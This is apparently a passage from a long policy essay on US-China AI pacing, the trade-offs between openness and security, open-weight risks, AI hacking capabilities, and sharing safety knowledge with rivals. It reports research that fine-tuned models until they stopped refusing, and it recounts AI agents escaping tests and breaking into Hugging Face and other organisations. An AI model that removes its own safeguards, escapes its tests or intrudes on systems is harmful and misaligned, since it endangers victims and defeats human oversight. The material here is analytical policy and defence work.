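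Qian thinks this has more to do with anxiety than with measurements. When tests show China behind, people point to its engineers, electricity or data. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it cannot turn the extra power into AI without advanced chips. It also trains many researchers, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian argues that neither advantage would matter much during a limited slowdown.

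A government could decide how large a lead it needs before slowing down by adding the delay it wants to the margin it means to keep. A year's delay and a three-month margin would require a 15-month lead, more than any of the estimates above. The figure might be wrong, but people could check whether the country had reached it. Anthropic's 12 to 24 months comes closest to such a figure, though the company presented it as a goal for 2028, not as the point at which to slow down. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) adds that a lead measured in months means little until someone specifies the capability, since one country could lead in mathematics and the other in factory robots.

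How the leader gets further ahead also matters. Qian notes that one obvious way is to push American AI forward, including by having AI improve itself, which is what Amodei wants to slow down. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) acknowledged a similar tension in his own company's strategy. A leading company has more influence over how others behave, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves itself, while keeping the export controls. The same month, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

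### What a wider lead does to the rival

Amodei wants China to join in restraint eventually, but widening the American lead may make China less willing. Bauschard warns that China could see an overwhelming American lead as a reason to act before the advantage becomes permanent. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* applies the model of Roussel and colleagues, in which a follower stops racing when it comes to fear disaster more, not when it has fewer chips. The article criticizes Amodei for devoting three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing.

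That model's numbers support the complaint, since a follower that is far behind must fear disaster more than twice as much as an evenly matched rival would have to before it will keep a mutual pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, the firms begin pacing only after the leader has let its rival catch up.

Anthropic takes the opposite view, that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. Amodei told ChinaTalk in an earlier interview that if the countries were neck and neck, it would be rational for both to keep pushing. *Racing to the Precipice* gives him some support, because in its model two teams that know they are almost equally capable take almost no precautions. A wider lead may therefore make the leader more careful and the follower less so. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to begin a dialogue on AI even though the American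 lead was much smaller than Anthropic wanted, but agreeing to talk is much easier than agreeing to slow down.

### Whether the United States can afford it

Defenders of caution also reply that it would slow development less than people fear. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that America had ten times China's computing power, worth a lead of one to two years, and argued that safety measures would reduce that lead too little to matter. This argument supports safety testing better than it supports pacing, which slows development on purpose. Parrack suggests that even pacing might cause little delay overall, because accidents also slow development. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

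Parrack argues mainly that the lead in models matters less than the lead in computing power. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. At half speed, the American laboratory would still move at 95% of the Chinese pace, and a six-month lead would last ten years. But that advantage should also widen the lead quickly when nobody is slowing down, unless Chinese laboratories keep up by copying or stealing. Parrack accepts that a lead China can copy overnight is illusory, and counts time to secure American laboratories among the benefits of pacing.

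Even if the two countries' models became equally good, Parrack adds, the United States could run far more copies. If China had one unit of computing power and the United States had nine, and each spent half a unit on research, the United States would have 8.5 units left for its economy and armed forces and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. This should reassure someone who expects AI to strengthen a country gradually, as more people and machines use it. Someone who expects the first superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage would not be reassured, because they think no number of weaker systems could make up for coming second.

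## What openness and security each mean

Amodei's plan for pacing would make AI companies more open to outside evaluators and more closed to Chinese developers. Evaluators would get the same access as employees, while Chinese developers would get fewer chips and fewer chances to copy American models. The two proposals are compatible because they concern different kinds of openness and guard against different dangers.

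### Four kinds of each

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, calls openness "a vector with multiple dimensions", because a developer can be very open in one respect and closed in another. Four kinds of openness matter most in the dispute over AI:

- **Published weights**, or open weights, give away the finished model.
- **Published research** explains how to build a model, and may include the code.
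- **Trade and access** means selling chips abroad, or letting foreigners use a model that stays on the developer's servers.
- **Safety disclosure** means telling others about safety methods, test results and incidents.

People also use the word "security" for four different goals:

- **Advantage over a rival state** is a lead that a country could use in war or diplomacy.
- **Protection from misuse** means stopping people from using AI to do deliberate harm.
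- **Protection from theft** means keeping weights and other secrets from spies and hackers.
- **Protection from accidents** means preventing harm that nobody intended, including harm from AI that escapes human control.

These goals are easy to confuse. During the Cold War, America's National Security Agency kept its cipher designs secret. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2002) writes in *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity* that it did so to deny its expertise to enemies, not because secrecy made the ciphers harder to break. Swire (2006), in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats the effect of disclosure on security as largely independent of its effect on a firm's competitive position, so a company that cites security may mainly be protecting its market share.

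| | Advantage over a rival | Protection from misuse | Protection from theft | Protection from accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Published weights** | Depends: the rival gets the model, but other countries may adopt it as their standard | Depends: both attackers and defenders get the model | Conflict: the developer gives the secret away | Depends: outsiders can study the model, but nobody can recall it |
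| **Published research** | Conflict: the follower learns the leader's methods | Depends: some knowledge helps attackers more than defenders | Depends: outside review improves security designs, but publishing a secret method gives it away | Depends: outsiders find faults, but the race gets closer |
| **Trade and access** | Depends: the rival gains capability, and the seller gains revenue and influence | Depends: some sellers can monitor buyers and cut them off | Conflict: users can distil a model, and chips let a thief run stolen weights | Depends: a stronger rival leaves less time for safety, but shared benefits reduce the need to hurry |
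| **Safety disclosure** | Depends: test results may reveal what a model can do | Depends: attackers may act on a report before defenders do | Support: companies can close the hole that a thief used elsewhere | Support: developers can avoid repeating a failure |

Openness clearly conflicts with security in three of the 16 pairs and clearly supports it in two. Even these five cases have exceptions. For example, publishing research helps a company hire because good researchers like to publish. In the other 11 pairs, the result depends on who receives the information or technology, what they can do with it and how competitors respond.

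### What has to stay secret

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published six principles for military ciphers. The second was that the enemy should be able to steal the system "without causing trouble". *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, which is that the security of a cipher should lie only in its keys, and its users should treat everything else as public. An army that loses a key can choose a new one, but if its cipher depends on a secret method and the enemy learns it, the army has to replace the method everywhere.

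Schneier points out that Kerckhoffs's principle requires only that a system stay secure if its design becomes known. It does not require publishing the design, though people often read it that way. Publishing is worthwhile when outsiders are able and willing to find faults and when others on the same side need similar systems. Ciphers meet both conditions, and Schneier could think of no secretly designed cipher that became public without outsiders finding flaws in it. Missile guidance fails the second condition, because enemies could use the information but few friends could. The positions of land mines must also stay secret, because they function as a key.

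A developer that follows Kerckhoffs's principle will assume that thieves know how it guards its models, and it may benefit from asking outsiders to examine those defences. But the principle gives it no reason to publish the weights. Weights are also not much like a key, because a developer can make a stolen key useless by changing it, but training a new model does not make a stolen one any less capable.

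*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) argues that secrecy is most effective the first time someone attacks, and much less so if attackers can try repeatedly with little effort or risk and learn from each attempt. For example, a hacker can test a firewall many times without the danger a soldier faces in testing a minefield. A chatbot's hidden safeguards are closer to the firewall, because users can send the chatbot thousands of questions.

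*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) accepts that hiding a system's workings makes it harder to attack, but warns that relying on this creates a false sense of security. It also identifies a problem with no good parallel in computer security. AI developers train and judge their systems by numerical measures, which people can game once they know them. A company that publishes the details of a safety test may therefore help others build models that pass it without being safer.

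### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared misuse. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, including the claim that attackers could build such a model anyway. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether those arguments carry over to AI.

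How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It helps most those who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range called the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this range depends on what the developer releases. Code is most useful to people who could not write it from a description, and weights are most useful to people who could not afford to train the model.

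The same two considerations apply to defenders, who also need a solution that works and is cheap to distribute. A software vendor can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. Locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master-key systems. Defenders gain even less from published nuclear research, since the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

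Shevlane and Dafoe think misuse of AI is generally harder to defend against than a software flaw because it often exploits social habits. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting familiar voices. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out benefits such as economic growth and scientific progress, so their conclusion is not a complete argument against publishing.

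They also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow, because every researcher could make this excuse.

They wrote when much of the concern was about fake text and speech. More recent models can find software flaws, and this part of the problem is closer to computer security, because a vendor can patch a flaw once it knows about it. A model that helps people design viruses is more like the centrifuge, because some viruses still have no vaccine. The balance therefore has to be worked out separately for each capability a model has.

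### How openness affects the race

Even a publication that helps no attacker may make accidents more likely by narrowing the gap between competitors. Bostrom argues that if everyone has the same algorithms and code, competitors will differ only in computing power and data. The leader then has less time to work on safety before others catch up, and it would lose its lead if it used a safe version of its AI that ran a hundred times slower.

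But outsiders can improve safety if they can examine the work. Bostrom suggests that they may help more with safety than with capability, because developers get plenty of evidence about how well their AI performs but can more easily fool themselves about its safety. Openness can also reduce the pressure to race if competitors expect a share of the benefits even when they lose.

He therefore judges each kind of openness separately. He considers sharing safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it does not reveal too much else, and generally welcomes openness about a project's goals. Openness about capabilities helps governments prepare but may intensify the race. For science and code, the timing matters. Knowledge published long before AI becomes dangerous will probably have spread anyway by the time the race is close, so publishing it early does little harm. But if a developer intends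 to stop publishing later, its present openness is not a firm commitment to keep sharing.

### Publishing a model's weights

The usual argument for withholding weights is that it delays attackers. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that it delays only people who can't get a similar model another way. A state agency might steal the weights, distil the model or use a foreign one, while volunteers who maintain free software may have none of these options.

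In his model, the chance that a group has found an adequate substitute after *t* years is 1 − exp(−λ*t*), where λ is the rate at which it finds one. His baseline values, which are assumptions and not measurements, are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. They give these results after one year:

| Group | Chance of a substitute if the developer withholds | Added by publishing |
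|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | About 0% | About 100 points |

Publication helps opportunists most, defenders less, and the best attackers least. Commey does not conclude that publishing is better, because that depends on how much harm each group of attackers would do, how much of it defenders would prevent, and how serious it is that released weights cannot be recalled. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible.

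A developer could also give the model to selected defenders before everyone else. This head start works only if the defenders put the model to use before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders take six months on average to do so, Commey's assumptions imply that a six-month head start works about 52% of the time and a one-year head start about 64%.

Publishing a model's weights has mixed effects on the risk of accidents. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts outside scrutiny and safety research among the benefits. But as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes, a developer that has published the weights can no longer monitor how people use the model or shut it down if it proves dangerous.

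### Publishing a software flaw

Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell the vendor first and the public later, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes such reports to vendors, gives them 120 days to release a fix. According to *SoK* (2026), the median time from report to release in a sample of 1,417 of the initiative's notices stayed between 96 and 119 days each year from 2016 to 2026.

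The delay gives the vendor a head start, but it cannot last forever, because attackers may find the flaw themselves and users need to know to install the fix. Keeping quiet after the fix does not hide the flaw completely either. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out that attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch before everyone has installed it.

Public notices of software flaws now usually come with a patch. *X.js* (2026) covers flaws in software for Node.js, a widely used system for running programs on servers. The share of notices with no recorded patch fell from 70% in the years up to 2018 to 6% in 2026. When a published flaw has a patch, openness generally protects people from misuse. But a government may still lose an advantage over a rival if its spies had been using that flaw to break into the rival's computers.

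### Selling chips to a rival

Selling a chip reveals no model weights or safety methods, so Kerckhoffs's principle does little to settle whether to allow the sale. A seller can also limit how many chips it supplies, and each chip goes to only one buyer, whereas anyone can copy a published file without limit.

People on both sides of the dispute over chip sales may want an advantage over China. A May 2026 article by the Internet Governance Project describes two ideas of technological leadership. Under one, America sells its chips worldwide, uses the revenue for research and keeps other countries dependent on its technology. Under the other, it keeps its best chips from China. The article favours selling, but says the best case for controls is that AI might prove decisive in a war with China.

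Renting out computing power in a data centre is a partial alternative to selling chips. The owner can cut off a customer it no longer trusts, but cannot take back a model that the customer has already trained and copied.

### Telling a rival about a dangerous incident

Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and break into computers at a Chinese power company. If the US government tells the Chinese government at once, Chinese engineers can start containing the damage, and Chinese officials have some reason to think the break-in was an accident. Xiao recommends that the two countries explore ways to communicate about AI incidents, especially when it is unclear who or what caused them.

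A full report could also do harm by showing criminals how to repeat the break-in or showing Beijing how the American model works. American officials had a similar dispute in 2004, when the Department of Homeland Security wanted to keep reports of telephone and data network failures secret because they might give terrorists a "virtual road map". In *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, Schneier (2004) replied that secrecy usually contributes only to a false sense of security.

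Washington could give Beijing a partial report. It could immediately say that the break-in was an accident, which computers were affected and how to stop the agents. Once vendors had fixed the flaws the agents used, it could explain those too, while keeping the model's weights and training methods secret. Beijing would still learn that an American company had a model capable of the attack, but it might already have learned that from the attack itself.

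## Open weights, misuse and defence

A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer watch for misuse, ban a customer or withdraw the model. In return, outsiders can study the model and use it to defend themselves without asking anyone's permission.

### The case against release

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones. Open models are available to more people, users can adapt them and run them on their own machines, and developers cannot recall them or monitor their use.

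Releasing a model's weights also removes most of its safeguards. Closed models rely partly on filters that screen requests and staff who close accounts, neither of which comes with the weights. Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can train it further until it stops refusing. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, warns that refusals are often easy to remove. Refusals hardly hindered the institute's own tests of recent open models.

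### The case for release

Outside researchers can examine an open model's workings, which some safety research requires. They can also repeat each other's experiments, which is harder with closed models because companies regularly retire them. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, as saying that some companies give special access to researchers working on defence, but that academics studying attacks find it much harder to get. Kapoor and colleagues point out that if a developer releases the weights without the training data, outsiders may still be unable to tell whether a model did well on a test because the answers were in that data.

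Open weights also let an organisation defend itself with a model that no supplier can change, withdraw or monitor. A hospital or a bank can run the model without sending its patients' or customers' data to another company.

A third benefit is that fewer systems depend on the same supplier. Kapoor and colleagues compare the risk of such dependence to Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws that put many computers at risk because they used processors from Intel and ARM. Open models are easier to customise, so services built on them may be less likely to fail in the same way. But this benefit shrinks if everyone customises the same few models, because the copies may share a flaw and the developer cannot make the owners of those copies fix it.

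Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers was unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting similar models. This is an argument about marginal risk, since a release adds little danger if attackers already have something just as good. Stoica also disliked the idea of leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies.

### How to assess marginal risk

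Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing marginal risk, to be applied to one kind of misuse at a time:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Work out how large the risk is without open models.
3. List the defences that exist without open models.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with anything new.
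6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

They checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found that only one covered them all. This helps to explain why researchers disagreed. One study showed that open models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, and others replied that the same information was already on the internet. Both claims can be true, because the first is about the threat and the second is about the risk that already exists without open models.

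The table applies the steps to two threats. The cyber column follows Kapoor and colleagues, who wrote in early 2024. They discuss biology only briefly, so the second column extends their method to it.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Helping a novice make a known pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | Someone without laboratory training asks a model for guidance |
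| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools | Much of the information is already public |
| Existing defences | Companies search their own code, reward people who report flaws and use several layers of protection | Laboratory work is difficult, and authorities can control materials |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Two early studies found little gain over using the internet |
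| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same models and fix what they find | No quick fix reaches everyone |
| Main uncertainty | Whether defenders will keep better access to the best tools | Whether test scores predict success in a laboratory |

On this evidence, Kapoor and colleagues considered the marginal risk low for finding software flaws. They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent, so the method does not always favour release. Open models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce, many of these models could run on a phone, and good defences were hard to find.

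The answer also depends on what the model is compared with. A new open model may add a lot to what an attacker can learn from a search engine, less to what they could get from a closed model by bypassing its safeguards, and nothing to what a recent open model can already do. Kapoor and colleagues accept that several comparisons can be reasonable. They also caution that their method doesn't weigh the risk against the benefits of release or account for unforeseen dangers.

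### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses two questions. The first, about total risk, is whether attackers could train the model to reach the company's "High" level of danger, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. The second, about marginal risk, is whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

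In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained the larger version of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, and then to score as high as possible on biology and hacking tests. They compared it with three Chinese open models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its High capability level.

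In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the best of the open models, and in tests run with the non-profit SecureBio it scored about three to five points above DeepSeek's R1. But on most tests, an existing open model did about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss, and even the altered version was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

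The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. Every version did worse than o3, and none of the models could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, misuse of tools or giving up too early, and had little to do with hacking itself. These results were reassuring in 2025, but they also suggested that models would get better at hacking as they got better at long tasks in general.

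OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High threshold and released it. The company was judging its own product, and Wallace and colleagues call their results noisy. They used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a real attacker might do better. But they did not give rival open models the same extra training, which probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was.

They also warn against relying on marginal risk alone. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of some dangerous ability, and a score of 70 would indicate a serious threat. If each new release beats the last by three points, the tenth will reach 70, even though each developer could truthfully say that its model added very little.

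### Filtering the training data

A model trained to refuse usually still has the knowledge it refuses to share, which is why refusals are easy to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning that knowledge. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text. Some models got the full data. For others, the researchers used a list of suspicious terms to pick out documents that might teach biology useful for weapons. The strictest filter removed about 8% of documents from the main stage of training. A milder version sent some documents to a second program for checking, to avoid throwing away harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

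The researchers tested the models with questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. When the models could not compare possible answers, the filtered ones did no better than chance, though they did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, in 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens. The models still resisted, for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

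But the filtered models did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer, so a model that can search the web might find and use the dangerous information that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the passage may not need the model much. A second kind of safeguard, added after training, made models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood every attack the researchers tried.

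They also acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, because anyone able to retrain a model briefly could continue for longer. They think an attacker would find it harder to get good training material. Researchers spent over $200,000 on a set of documents and tests about fairly harmless biology, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble. Nobody has yet measured how much protection this difficulty gives. The models were also small and weak, and the tests measured knowledge, not the ability to carry out a project.

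OpenAI tried a milder measure, with a less encouraging result. It trained gpt-oss on about half as much biology text as o4-mini, one of its closed models, but the two did about equally well on biology tests. Half the material on a subject may be enough for a model to learn it.

O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to suppress precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as abusive language. Hacking is harder to filter out than biology because it draws on ordinary programming, which developers want their models to learn.

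### How open models compare at hacking

AISI tested open and closed models on 70 short cyber tasks, from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

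The institute also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack by themselves. Its simulated company network has about 20 machines, and breaking into all of it requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, while V4-Pro did worse than an older and weaker Claude model. AISI concludes that open models were four to seven months behind at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

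The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker with a limited budget might prefer 70 attempts with the weakest of these models to one with the strongest.

These networks had no staff watching for intruders, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-defended company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It also cautions that open models may not soon match the big advance that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April.

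An early test suggested that open-weight models hadn't caught up with closed ones by July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, found Moonshot AI's new model well below the most recent closed models. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

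### Attackers and defenders in 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried closed models, which blocked their requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers, so the attack data and passwords in the logs never left the company. They finished in hours what would usually take days.

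Sherman (2026) observes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a Chinese open model helped an American company respond to an attack by American models. The attack also did not depend on open weights, since OpenAI had kept at least one of the models involved unreleased.

Hugging Face was better equipped than a typical victim, since its business is hosting shared models and it had the experts and computers to run a large one at short notice. It recommends that others choose and check such a model before an attack, but it does not treat the episode as an argument against safeguards on closed models. Developers of closed models could solve part of the problem by giving security teams a less restricted version in advance. A team without prior approval would still need an open model or a slower method.

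Three months later, attackers were using a Chinese model. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) summarises findings by the security company CrowdStrike about an espionage group it links to China and calls Vapor Panda. For 11 days from 17 October, the group used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. Targets included foreign ministries, telephone companies and American defence and chip firms. The agents ran mostly on DeepSeek, with help from a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group was active inside nine organisations. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company told another outlet that the attackers had got into about 140, but this figure includes cases in which it had only moderate confidence.

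The agents mostly used familiar techniques. Against a Greek government body, a human operator supplied login keys from 2022 that apparently had not been changed since. What was new was the agents' speed. A CrowdStrike executive said a person at a keyboard typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while the agents could exceed 1,500. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike's judgement that one operator could probably pursue more targets, with a wider range of techniques, than is feasible by hand.

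It is less clear how much the attackers gained from DeepSeek's open weights. Reports of the campaign do not establish whether the group ran its own copy of the model or used an online service, which could have cut off the group's access. A program called ARTEX controlled the agents. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* describes it as apparently able to use models from Anthropic and OpenAI as well. ARTEX was itself open source. Its developer withdrew it in October because of misuse, but copies still circulate.

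Other evidence suggests that closed models' safeguards do make misuse harder. In August, NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reported research by the Taiwanese firm TeamT5, which found that groups tied to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since adopting AI. TeamT5's chief analyst said the groups preferred DeepSeek because it was fairly powerful and had few safeguards, while Western models took a lot more effort to misuse. Some hackers used ChatGPT or Claude Code anyway. TeamT5 had seen no attacks with Kimi K3, and thought it was too expensive for hackers to run.

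These events have made part of the 2024 cyber assessment out of date. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attackers who had successfully used open models to find software flaws. The 2026 campaigns involved more than finding flaws, but they leave little doubt that attackers now find open models useful. The assessment also assumed that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools. In July, Hugging Face could not use the best tools for much of the work, even though it was willing to pay for them.

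### Choices between open and closed

A developer can delay publishing the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July, and the British and American institutes tested it in between. Eleven days may be enough to discover a danger but leaves little time to fix it. A longer delay helps defenders only if they can use the model or know what flaws it has found. According to Ding and Anderson, two journalists who covered the new caution among Chinese developers, Z.ai warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. A developer that waits also risks losing users to a less careful rival, whose release may make the delay pointless.

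Developers can also publish models that are worse at attacking. The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* reports that Tencent released Hy4 in November 2026 after removing training data on writing attack code, taking software apart and testing networks by breaking into them. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* adds that nobody had independently verified these results and that the restricted model still beat its predecessor.

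Moonshot's filter slowed the growth of hacking ability in its open models but didn't stop it. The company said it aimed not to publish weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". That frontier includes closed models, so Moonshot could keep its word and still release the most dangerous open model yet. Someone with enough money and suitable data might restore some of what the filter removed, and hackers can keep using older models. Filtering also removes skills that defenders use to take apart hostile software and to test their own networks by attacking them. A model with Hy4's gaps might have been less useful to Hugging Face in July.

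Alibaba went further and withheld the weights of its latest Qwen model. These decisions followed a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, so the companies may have been anticipating the law as well as worrying about misuse.

The third choice is to accept that open models will catch up, and to use the months before they do to prepare. AISI calls the gap a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. If open models took four to seven months to match the closed models of April 2026, the window would close between August and November. AISI does not claim that the gap will stay the same, and defenders cannot know how long they have.

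The window is also of little use to people outside the selected organisations with access to the best models, or to those who do not act on what others find. CrowdStrike's advice after the October attacks was mostly routine, such as installing updates and replacing old keys. The Greek government body could have replaced its keys from 2022 without the help of a frontier model.

A few months would achieve even less in biology, where defenders have no equivalent of a software patch. Filtering looks more promising there than for hacking, since a model can lose some specialised knowledge of pathogens and still be good at most of what people want from it.

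## Sharing safety knowledge with a rival

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives them to everyone, including criminals. By contrast, a government can tell one rival how to avoid accidents without sharing its models or chips. It may have selfish reasons to do so, because an AI accident abroad could spread through shared software to hospitals and banks at home, or the rival's army could mistake a malfunction for an attack.

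### When helping a rival pays

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that an accident in the follower's laboratories would do the leader 100 points of harm, and that the leader's advice would cut the chance of an accident from 10% to 6%. The advice would reduce the leader's expected harm by four points, so the leader should share it if the follower's gain in strength would do the leader less harm than that.

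But a follower that feels safer may also speed up. If this cancelled about 30% of the advice's benefit, as it did in Gan's model of competing laboratories, about three points would remain.

A government that cared only about its lead over the follower would have no reason to help, since an accident that hurt both countries equally would not change that lead.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority, usually by requiring a code. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) write in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that this was possible because both countries plainly benefited from preventing an accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough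 to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons.

So the United States disclosed how to lock a bomb without revealing how to build a better one. It could also keep its own codes secret. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a good lock stays secure even if others know how it works, as long as they don't have the code.

The locks could have made Soviet forces more useful, because a government that trusts its locks can hand weapons to more units, though they did not make the bombs more powerful. American officials evidently thought a rival with better control of its weapons was less dangerous.

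The United States was less generous with later, more complex nuclear safety technology, which it withheld from China in the 1990s but shared in part with Russia after the Cold War. Jeffrey Ding compares several cases in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) and attributes the difference largely to the technology. A speech or a diagram can convey a simple idea, but engineers usually have to work together to pass on a complex method, and they need some trust to do this without revealing secrets.

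Some kinds of AI safety knowledge may be easier to share with a rival than others. A laboratory could explain in a page why it tests agents on computers with no internet connection. But helping a rival build a reliable system for monitoring agents might take months of joint work, during which each side would learn a lot about the other's models.

### Sorting AI safety work by risk

Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways in which cooperation on AI safety could harm a country. It could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They then rate four areas of work on these risks.

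| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Rival catches up | Other secrets revealed | Chance to do damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols, including incident standards | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

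The researchers conclude that verification and protocols may suit rivals best, though they don't rule out the other two kinds of cooperation. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements and don't cover how much good each kind would do. Protocols are rated highest partly because they mostly contain what everyone already knows, which also limits what a rival can learn from them about safety.

### Verification

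Verification means checking a claim about an AI system or the resources behind it, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. It usually reveals less than an open-ended investigation. For example, confirming that a developer used a particular set of documents is a narrower task than finding out everything the developer used.

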